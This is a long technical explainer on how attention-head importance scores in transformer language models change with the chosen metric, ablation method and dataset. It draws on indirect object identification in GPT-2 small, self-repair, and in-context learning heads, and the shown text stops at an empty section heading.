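# How attention head importance depends on the metric and the data

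## What an attention head importance score measures

An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between words inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. To find out which heads a model needs for some behaviour, researchers remove one head at a time, run the model again and record how much its output changes. The head's importance score is that change, summarised as one number over a set of inputs. People rank heads by this score to explain how a model works, make it smaller or change what it does. The same head can be near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another, because researchers have to make choices at every step of the procedure.

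### What a head computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model predicts "Mary". At each token position the model keeps a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer calculates something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream, and the model uses it to make its prediction at that position.

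A layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP, a block that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used often in this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what a head does in three steps. First, the head computes a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j, from the residual stream x_j at each position j. Then, for each position i, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Finally, it multiplies that average by W_O and adds the result, W_O r_i, to the residual stream at position i. Training fixes the matrices W_V and W_O, but the attention weights A_ij depend on the text. The head computes them by comparing the vector at position i with the vectors at positions up to i, and for each i they sum to one. A head that puts nearly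 all its weight on "Mary" when i is the final "to" will carry information about that name to the position where the model must predict the next word.

Textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as one stacked block multiplied by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to each head adding its own vector separately. Removing one head's vector from the sum therefore leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged, but it changes the input to heads in later layers.

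### From the residual stream to a prediction

After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. The result is a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives probabilities. It follows that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits:

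P(Mary) / P(John) = exp(logit of Mary − logit of John)

The final residual stream is a sum, so each head's vector contributes a definite amount to the logit of "Mary" if we hold the rescaling fixed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this amount the head's direct effect. A head can also have an indirect effect, when later components use what it wrote. The appendix to *Successor Heads* (2023) separates direct, indirect and total effects. An ordinary ablation lets everything after the head run as usual, so it measures the total effect.

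The total effect cannot be calculated from the direct effect, so measuring it requires running the model again. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that updates to the stream are additive, but every later layer is a non-linear function of the stream, so changing one term changes the terms after it in ways that simple subtraction cannot predict.

### Taking a head out

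*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that a transformer has no neutral "off" value for a head's output. Removing a head therefore means replacing its output with something else, and three replacements are common.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), one of the founding studies of head importance, removed heads this way. But zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) suggests that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and it found the results of zero ablation noisy.

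Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of reference set is part of the method. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average therefore keeps the grammar but not the information that one name occurs twice.

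Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output that the same head produces on a different input. Rushing and Nanda used other, mostly unrelated passages of pretraining text as the different inputs.

Activation patching is the same operation with a carefully chosen second input. The researcher pairs the original prompt with a comparison prompt that differs in one respect, for example "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs: one on the original prompt, storing the activations; one on the comparison prompt; and one on the comparison prompt with a single stored activation copied in. If the copied activation brings back "Mary", that component carries something that matters to the choice of name. This is called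 denoising. In noising, which is resample ablation with a matched second prompt, the researcher instead copies an activation from the comparison prompt into the run on the original prompt and checks whether the model stops giving the right answer.

Noising and denoising can disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why with a toy case in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a component C works only if it gets the right input from both A and B. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both look important, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still wrong. Now suppose C works if either A or B is right. Noising A alone does no harm because B is still right, while denoising A alone restores the answer. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary given everything else, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

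### The score as one formula

Nearly all ablation scores in the literature fit a single pattern. For a head h and a metric m on which higher is better,

importance of h = summary over x drawn from D of [ m(model on x) − m(model on x with h's output replaced by r) ]

The part in square brackets is the per-example effect. If the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3.5 in the intact model and by 2.9 after the ablation, the effect on that prompt is 0.6. The effect is positive when the head was helping and negative when the model does better without it. A metric on which lower is better, such as the loss (the negative log probability of the correct token), enters the formula with its sign reversed. Denoising starts from the comparison prompt, so its effect is m after patching minus m before. This difference is often divided by the gap between the original and comparison runs, so that 1 means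 full recovery.

The formula has four free choices:

- the metric m, which picks out the feature of the output that counts;
- the replacement r, which settles what "removed" means;
- the summary, which turns many per-example effects into one number, usually by a plain average;
- the data D, which can be a set of near-identical template sentences, a benchmark or ordinary text.

The following sections vary these four one at a time. None of them is a property of the head. A statement like "this head is important" doesn't specify any of them, so two papers that both make it may have measured quite different things.

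In a 2019 study, Michel and colleagues removed individual attention heads from a model that translated English into French, replacing each head's output with zero. They tested the model on a standard set of news sentences and scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. BLEU gives one score for the whole test set, so no separate step was needed to combine scores across sentences. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the model's encoder, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for half of those the translations improved.

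Some scores only approximate the formula. For pruning, the same authors used a gradient-based score that needs less computation. It uses a single forward and backward pass to estimate how sensitive the loss is to each head. Other methods rank heads by their behaviour and use ablation only as a later check, and these rankings can be badly wrong. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares several ways of finding the heads that fetch information from a long text. In Qwen3-8B, a far larger model than GPT-2 small, ablating the top 50 heads by contribution to the logits reduced the answer-quality score from 0.401 to zero. On the same benchmark, ablating the top 50 by a token-matching criterion reduced it only to 0.337, and ablating just the top 5 by that criterion raised it slightly.

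### The running example

The prompt about John and Mary is an example of a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Each sentence names two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops where the other name should come. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and worked out which heads of GPT-2 small perform the task. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task because so much is known about it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it partly to compare new findings with the existing literature.

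Even the reported performance of GPT-2 small on IOI varies. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, because much of the probability went to words other than the two names. The 2026 study reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

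The heads behind this performance fall into classes, and the main ones work as a chain:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the end of the prompt, pick up that signal and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
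| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |

L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. The full circuit consists of the 26 heads held responsible for the task. It includes a few helper classes and eight "backup" name movers, which do little until the regular name movers are removed.

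Ablating the two negative heads makes GPT-2 small better at IOI, so their scores on that task are negative. But McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two, L10H7, on ordinary web text and found that it lowers the model's loss overall. Its main role there is to suppress words that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the context, such as the second "love" in "All's fair in love and love". On IOI the repeated word is the right answer, so the head's score changes sign with the data and the metric even though the head does much the same thing in both settings.

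### Self-repair

Self-repair is a change in later components that partly makes up for the removal of a head. It makes the head's ablation score smaller than its contribution in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. They found self-repair across model families on ordinary pretraining text. It was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and perhaps 30% of it came from the final rescaling step.

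On IOI, the effect is large enough to make the name movers, which write the answer, look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues removed all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, saw it fall by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. The backups look unimportant too, because they do little in the intact model. The best score that Gong and colleagues tried on the intact model separated the eight known backups from other heads only modestly (0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measuring how much each head's ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed raised that figure to 0.941.

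The cause of self-repair is still disputed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some components oppose the head's effect all along, and that removing the head takes away what they were opposing without switching anything on. This explanation fits the negative heads, which McDougall and colleagues credit with 39% of the self-repair on IOI, but it less obviously fits the backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues found their pattern in seven of the ten IOI heads they could test, and their other evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, so the general claim needs more support. The dispute makes little difference to the score, because an ablation measures what the model loses after everything downstream has responded.

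### What the rankings are for

Researchers looking for circuits want to find every head that takes part in a behaviour, including those that work against the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that leaving out the negative heads can make an incomplete circuit look better than the whole model. A ranking for this purpose has to include heads with large negative scores, and it probably needs a second round of ablations with the obvious heads already removed.

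Pruning uses importance scores to find the heads a model can do without. Michel and colleagues removed 20% of the heads from their translation model and 40% from BERT, an early language model, with no noticeable harm. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster. The data used to score heads for pruning should resemble the data the smaller model will handle. In transformers trained on tables of data, *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) found the important heads in different places for different datasets. Scores from removing one head at a time can also underestimate the damage from removing many at once. Gong and colleagues found that on IOI, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate scores.

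Steering changes a model's output by intervening on its activations while it runs, and it needs heads that can change the output by themselves. Noising is a poor way to find such heads. In the toy case where C needs both A and B, noising ranks A as important, but setting A to the desired value without changing B has no effect on the output. A denoising score, measured on the prompts whose output one wants to change, is closer to the right test.

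## How each output metric responds to removing the same head

For a fixed head, replacement value and prompt, the model produces one list of logits with the head intact and another with the head ablated. A metric turns these two lists into a number. The usual metrics can rank the same heads differently, even from the same logits, because their formulas differ.

### The formulas

The symbol ℓ_v denotes the logit of token v, A the correct token, and B a chosen wrong token ("Mary" and "John" in the IOI prompt). The probability of token v is p_v = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A prime marks a value after the ablation, and all logarithms are natural.

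| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logit | ℓ_A |
| Logit difference | ℓ_A − ℓ_B, which equals log(p_A / p_B) |
| Probability | p_A |
| Log probability | log p_A = ℓ_A − log Σ_u exp(ℓ_u); the loss is −log p_A |
| Accuracy | 1 if ℓ_A is the largest logit, otherwise 0 |
| Rank | the number of tokens with a larger logit than A |
| KL divergence | Σ_v p_v log(p_v / p′_v) |

Unlike the other metrics, KL divergence compares two whole distributions and needs no correct answer. It is the average rise in loss that removing the head would cause if the next token were sampled from the intact model's predictions. It can't be negative, because no other distribution predicts those tokens better on average than the one that generated them. In denoising, Zhang and Nanda measure the KL divergence from the original run before and after the patch, then subtract the second value from the first. That difference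 can be negative, but its sign only shows whether the patch moved the output towards the original run (positive) or away from it (negative).

Some studies use variants of these metrics. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) defines the margin as ℓ_A minus the largest logit of any other token. It uses the margin alongside the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL.

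### What one logit is worth

If every logit except ℓ_A is fixed and S is the sum of the exponentials of the other logits, then p_A = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + S). The slope of p_A with respect to ℓ_A is p_A(1 − p_A), which peaks at 0.25 when p_A is 0.5 and falls towards zero at both ends. The slope of log p_A is 1 − p_A, which is close to 1 when the model assigns the answer a low probability and close to 0 when that probability is near 1. The slope of the logit difference is always 1.

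So the same head can earn very different scores on different prompts. Here is what happens when its removal takes exactly 1 off the correct logit:

| Probability before removal | Fall in logit difference | Fall in probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

Averaging a head's effect over prompts gives some prompts more weight than others for reasons unrelated to the head's output. Prompts where the model was undecided contribute most to a probability score, while prompts it was getting badly wrong contribute most to a loss score.

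Heimersheim and Nanda show the effect by patching GPT-2 medium on a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability. After that, the log probability hardly moves, although the logits can still change. The rank of the answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last competing tokens, and is flat elsewhere. Accuracy changes just as abruptly. If many heads each add a little, the whole effect on accuracy can appear to come from the one head that happens to make the answer the top prediction, or none of the heads may appear to matter.

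The loss also depends on the wrong answer's logit, ℓ_B. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the slope of the loss in ℓ_B is p_B, the wrong answer's probability, so lowering ℓ_B barely reduces the loss when that answer is already improbable. A head that lowers ℓ_B in this case gets a small score on the loss, but its score on the logit difference includes the full reduction.

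If the ablation subtracts a small amount δ_v from the logit of each token v, KL is about half the variance of δ_v, with each token weighted by its probability. Subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves KL at zero because the probabilities don't change. Reversing the sign of every change leaves KL roughly the same, so KL doesn't show the direction of the changes. Halving the changes cuts KL to about a quarter, which makes weak heads look weaker relative to strong ones than they do on the other continuous metrics.

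### Three heads compared

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens. A, the correct name, has a logit of 4; B, the wrong name, has 2; and C, which represents all other tokens, has 2.5. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 12.2, which sum to 74.2, so the probabilities are 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16.

Three heads contribute to these logits. Head P adds 1 to A. Head Q adds 2 to both A and B, so it makes both names more likely without favouring either. Head R subtracts 1 from A, which makes it a negative head. Removing a head undoes its contribution, so without Q the logits are 2, 0 and 2.5, and the probabilities are 0.36, 0.05 and 0.59.

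| Metric | Remove P | Remove Q | Remove R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit of A | 1 | 2 | −1 | Q, P, R |
| Fall in logit difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | P, Q, R |
| Fall in probability of A | 0.23 | 0.38 | −0.15 | Q, P, R |
| Rise in loss | 0.37 | 0.72 | −0.18 | Q, P, R |
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | Q, P, R |
| Top answer changes | no | yes | no | Q, then P and R tied |

Q ranks first on every metric except the logit difference, where it scores zero because it adds 2 to both A and B. If we rank by absolute value, P and R tie for first on the logit difference and Q comes last.

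P and R write equal and opposite amounts, yet R looks weaker on probability, loss and KL. This is because removing P moves the model towards p = 0.5, where the probability curve is steep, while removing R moves it towards certainty, where the curve is flat. In the KL row, R also looks the same as a slightly weaker helpful head, even though it hurts the answer.

Whether Q should rank first depends on what one is trying to explain. Q affects whether the model predicts a name next, while P affects which name it predicts. Both matter for the loss on IOI, because GPT-2 small puts much of its probability on words other than the two names. A researcher who wants to know how the model chooses between the two names has good reason to use a metric in which Q's effect cancels.

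That cancellation also depends on which wrong token we choose. If we compare A with C instead of B, the logit difference falls by 1, 2 and −1, and Q moves to the top of the ranking. Dura and colleagues' margin gives the same three numbers because C is always the wrong token with the highest logit.

The accuracy row also depends on treating C as a single token. If thousands of tokens shared C's probability, A would still be the top answer without Q, with probability 0.36, and accuracy would be the same for all three ablations. A two-way accuracy that only checks whether A beats B wouldn't change either.

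### The properties of each metric

Heimersheim and Nanda compare five kinds of metric on four properties, with IOI as their example:

| Metric | Continuous? | Linear in the model's confidence? | Separates "Mary" from "John" regardless of how likely a name is? | False positive when a patch breaks the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit | Yes | Typically | Yes | Maybe |
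| Log probability | Yes | Not near p = 1 | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy, rank and other discrete metrics | No | No | No | No |

The "yes" for whether the plain logit separates the two names looks too generous, because removing Q lowers the logit of A by 2 without changing the preference between A and B. The same paper warns that a plain logit can pick up components that raise many logits together. It suggests shifting the logits so that their average is zero, which removes a boost shared by the whole vocabulary but hardly changes one shared by a few hundred names.

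The false positive in the last column arises in denoising. The model starts from the comparison prompt, where it favours "John", so the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is negative, say −3.5. Suppose the patched activation breaks the model and leaves every token equally likely. The logit difference rises to 0. If the original prompt gives +3.5, that counts as 50% recovery, although the patch has given the model no information favouring "Mary". The probability of "Mary" would instead fall. Zhang and Nanda found an average of 0.03 for the original answer on their comparison prompts, and an even spread over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would reduce it to 0.00002.

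Probability has its own weakness in the same setting. If it starts at 0.03, it can rise by up to 0.97 but fall by only 0.03, so a head that works against the correct answer has almost no measurable effect. Zhang and Nanda argue that probability must miss these negative heads whenever the comparison prompt pushes the correct answer's probability close to zero, and they saw this happen on IOI.

The table omits KL because it doesn't target a particular answer. This makes KL a natural choice for studying everything a head does. McDougall and colleagues used it to test how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains. They compared two ablations on ordinary web text. One replaced the head's whole direct contribution with its mean, and the other deleted everything except copy suppression. The second ablation's average KL was 23.1% of the first's, so they estimated that copy suppression explains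 76.9% of the head's behaviour. KL is less suited to a narrow task because it also rises with changes unrelated to that task.

### Logits and the residual sum

The argument for using logits is that the residual stream is a sum, so with the final rescaling held fixed, each head adds a definite amount to each logit. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name adds 1 to the logit difference on every IOI prompt, whatever the other heads do. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes logits the natural unit, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but not to a probability.

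Because the total effect is a sum, part of the model can score above 1 even when researchers normalise scores so that 1 means full recovery, as with a circuit that leaves out the negative heads. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the whole residual stream at two word positions and recovered about 120% of the change in logit difference that swapping the entire input produced. A score above 1 means that the rest of the model shifted the result in the opposite direction, not that the patched part does more than the whole model.

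The final rescaling complicates the argument. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

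Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half of what the head contributed. At a ratio of 1.04 the change is +0.08, so removing a helpful head raises the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals under zero ablation. For L11H2 in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

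This affects the logit difference less than it affects a single logit. The amplification acts on the existing difference, which averages 3.56 on IOI. If the ratio is 1.02 and the head contributes 0.5 to the difference, removing the head changes the difference by 0.07 − 0.51 = −0.44.

Gradient-based scores have the same problem. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that ordinary gradients include the compensating growth of other components and so underestimate the component being scored. It corrects this by treating the rescaling factor as a constant in the backward pass.

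To measure the effect of the rescaling, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, calculated each head's direct effect on the correct token in GPT-2 small twice, once with the scale held fixed and once with it recomputed after subtracting the head. On 1,000 passages of text, the two results differed by 49% of the average effect. They then fine-tuned a version of the model without layer normalisation, which had a loss less than 0.1 higher, and the difference disappeared. The 49% applies to single logits on ordinary text, so the error for a logit difference on a template task may well be smaller.

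Heads that respond to the model's confidence weaken the argument, regardless of how the rescaling is handled. For example, L10H7 suppresses a word only when the model is already predicting it. If an earlier head adds 1 to the logit of "love" in "All's fair in love and", L10H7 subtracts some of that, so the net effect is less than 1. Removing the earlier head leaves L10H7 with less to suppress. The amount a head like L10H7 adds depends on the existing logits, so there is no fixed contribution for the logit difference to recover.

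### Metrics on whole answers

So far the metric has looked at one token, but many tasks call for an answer of several words or several pages. The simplest extension adds up log probabilities. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) gives the formula for an answer y_1, …, y_n to a prompt x:

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Each term is conditioned on the earlier part of the answer, so the sum measures how likely one fixed text is under the model. A head's score is the change in that likelihood when the head is removed.

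A few tokens can dominate such a sum. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compares the output distributions of two modes of the same model, at three model sizes. The KL divergence is 17 to 20 nats at the first token of the response and 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token after that. The first token contributes more than several hundred later tokens combined, and the paper's main metric excludes it. A score that included it would mostly measure how the model begins its response.

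The alternative is to let the ablated model write its own answer and grade it. This metric has a threshold at every token, because each token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied how token choices affect the final answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 multiple-choice questions. At each position in a chain of reasoning, they sampled 200 continuations for every plausible next token and recorded the final answers. The distribution of answers barely changed over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few forking points, sometimes after a single token.

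*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes similar "critical tokens", where a mistake by the model makes the final answer wrong. The model is also much less certain about these tokens than about others, so a small change in a logit is more likely to change which token it picks. A head that shifts the logits only slightly at a critical token can therefore change the final answer, even though a head with a larger effect elsewhere may not.

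But some early tokens have little effect on whether the answer is correct. On a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced the model to begin with each of the 20 most likely opening tokens in turn, and accuracy barely changed. An ablation that changed the opening token would therefore produce a large KL divergence at that position but almost no change in accuracy.

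Using the first token to stand for the whole answer is risky. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write in reply to multiple-choice questions, especially when the models are likely to refuse. Even when the first token belongs to the answer, several first tokens may be correct. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a box can hold two objects, and the model may name them in either order. The study therefore checks whether the k correct objects are among the k most likely first tokens.

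Scoring the final answer also counts failures that have little to do with the skill under study. Dura and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the first token of the final answer, then zero-ablated them while Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 32 arithmetic word problems step by step. The intact model solved 21 problems. It solved none without the heads chosen by Jensen–Shannon divergence, and 12 without a random set of heads. Some failed answers omitted the phrase "The answer is", and others included material from the worked example in the prompt. The heads clearly matter for producing a correct answer, but the drop to zero doesn't show that they do the arithmetic.

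Accuracy on final answers also has little room to fall when the intact model is often wrong. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies counting in long texts, the intact models got only 13 to 29% of final answers right without written reasoning. Removing the selected heads lowered accuracy at some settings, but the difference from removing random heads was weak and inconsistent. The paper also scored a different set of heads by whether the model named the next item correctly while reasoning, and it warns against comparing head importance across the two tests.

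Scoring long answers also requires a rule for replies that never finish. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed 512 of a reasoning model's 1,920 heads and counted a mathematics problem as wrong if the model had not answered within 16,384 tokens. Accuracy was 28% without the "receiver" heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and 37% without the same number of other heads. Leaving out the unfinished replies changed the figures to 29% and 39%, so the rule made little difference here. Removing 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect on accuracy.

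## Experiments in which changing the metric changed the important heads

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of metric changes the results of activation patching on real models. They took 500 IOI prompts, made each comparison prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", and applied denoising to one head of GPT-2 small at a time. They counted a head as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads.

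### Negative heads and the probability metric

Zhang and Nanda detected seven heads when they used logit difference as the metric. Five of them (L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 and L9H9) help the model choose "Mary", and the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, work against it. They detected the same seven heads with KL divergence, and all but L11H10 with probability.

The reason is that "Mary" started with an average probability of only 0.03, which left little room for a fall. Across all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the threshold for negative heads at 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Copying in the output of L11H10 lowered the probability by 0.022, nearly three-quarters of its starting value, but reaching the threshold would have required a 90% drop.

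Zhang and Nanda then used comparison prompts with three unrelated names, which cut the average probability of the original answer to 0.0005. They detected neither negative head when they measured probability, but could still detect them when they measured logit difference. Both metrics measure how much a head favours the right name, and L11H10 lowers that name's logit whichever metric the researcher uses.

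KL divergence is not always a safe substitute. In another test, Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and the "Mary" with random names and kept the second "John". They repeated the comparison on two more tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. In the docstring task, a four-layer model has to fill in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

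| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" changed | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9; negative: L10H7, L11H10 | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9; negative: L10H7 | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9; negative: L10H7, L11H10 |
| IOI, first two names changed | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0; negative: L10H7, L11H10 | L9H9 | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 |
| Greater-than | L6H9, L7H10, L8H11, L9H1, L10H4 | L7H10, L8H11, L9H1 | L6H9, L7H10, L8H11, L9H1; negative: L10H7 |
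| Docstring, last position | L2H3, L3H0, L3H5, L3H6 | L3H0, L3H6 | L2H3, L3H0, L3H6 |

In every row, the heads detected using probability as the metric are a subset of those detected using logit difference. In the second row, KL divergence misses both negative heads. A floor on the metric can't explain this, because KL divergence grows without limit as the probability of "Mary" approaches zero. The detection rule may be partly responsible. A few very large effects widen the standard deviation, so weaker effects fall within it. With a cut-off, a small difference in score can also change which heads are listed, so some of the missing heads may have fallen just short.

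On greater-than, the logit difference is the sum of the logits of all later years minus the sum for all earlier years, so a very unlikely year counts as much as a likely one. Summed probability depends mostly on the years to which the model assigns high probability. KL also covers tokens that aren't years, which might be why L10H7 appears only in the KL column.

### Where a model recalls a fact

The same study found that the metric can change where a computation appears to happen. This experiment tested MLP layers, not heads, so it supports only the general point about metrics. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They patched five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, at each token position, and divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total effect at its middle tokens.

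The ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Corrupting the subject with random noise instead of swapping it gave ratios of 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with logit difference, so which position came out ahead depended on the metric. The same tendency appeared in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

Both metrics again measure how far a patch restores the right answer, and the curve that turns logits into probabilities probably accounts for much of the gap. Starting from a probability of 0.01, raising the correct logit by 2 adds about 3.6 times as much probability as raising it by 1. A position with a somewhat larger effect on the logits can therefore look far more important when the metric is probability.

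Dividing by a small probability can exaggerate a peak even more. For arithmetic in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a metric from earlier work that includes the rise in the correct answer's probability divided by its starting value. That value was usually tiny, and the metric gave an extremely sharp peak across the MLP layers.

Metrics with very different formulas can agree on which heads matter most. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure of how closely an internal vector matches a target vector, and the same heads ranked highest under both. The comparison covers only one task, but it suggests that head rankings can stay the same when the metric changes, if both metrics track the same change in the model.

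### The allowed labels and the right label

During in-context learning, a model is given several solved examples of a task in its prompt and completes a new one without further training. The examples might be film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". To answer correctly, the model has to give one of the allowed labels and choose the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, score heads separately for these two jobs.

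Let a be a head's output at the last position of the prompt, and let u_y be the vector in the unembedding matrix that produces the logit of label y. With y* as the right label, the two scores are:

task recognition = length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the labels' vectors

task learning = [ average over wrong labels y′ of a · (u_y* − u_y′) ] / task recognition

A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally gets a nonzero task recognition score but a task learning score of zero. The recognition score is a length and can't be negative, so a head that lowers all the labels can score as high as one that raises them. Doubling a head's output doubles its recognition score but leaves its learning score unchanged, because the learning score depends only on the output's direction.

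Yang and colleagues checked the scores by ablation, mainly in Llama3-8B, on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt. Removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also collapsed. Removing the top 3% of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but lowered the share of allowed labels by only about 10%. Accuracy falls in both cases, so a ranking by accuracy alone would mix the two kinds of head. The two scores measure different quantities, much as the probability that GPT-2 small outputs any name differs from its preference for "Mary" over "John".

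Yang and colleagues also tried to find the heads that favor the right label by ranking heads by their direct contribution to that label's logit. This mostly selected heads that raise the logits of every label. Removing true task-learning heads should reduce the model to guessing among the labels, but removing these heads did not. The raw logit was a poor measure of how much a head favors the right label over the others, because it includes the boost that the wrong labels also receive.

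The name "task learning" may be too strong. When Yang and colleagues swapped the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive", removing the task-learning heads raised accuracy. If those heads had learned the mapping from the prompt, they should have learned the swapped one. Instead, they seem to favour the ordinary meaning of the labels, at least in part.

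Task-recognition heads overlapped much more between datasets than task-learning heads did. In a stricter test, the researchers identified recognition heads on one set of film reviews, then measured accuracy on the six other datasets with those heads removed. In the three Llama models, accuracy fell almost to zero on a second set of film reviews and on two datasets with true-or-false style labels, so the heads are not tied to the words "positive" and "negative". Accuracy fell less on two other datasets, and less overall in the Qwen models.

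These experiments include Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, both compressed to 4-bit precision, which are larger than the models in most work on head importance. The separation between recognition heads and task-learning heads held up in both. How useful each kind was for steering depended on the task. In classification, adding the outputs of recognition heads to a prompt with no examples restored most of the lost accuracy. For writing positive or negative film reviews, the outputs of task-learning heads gave better-rated text in nearly every model, but steering made the reviews worse in Yi-34B.

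### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

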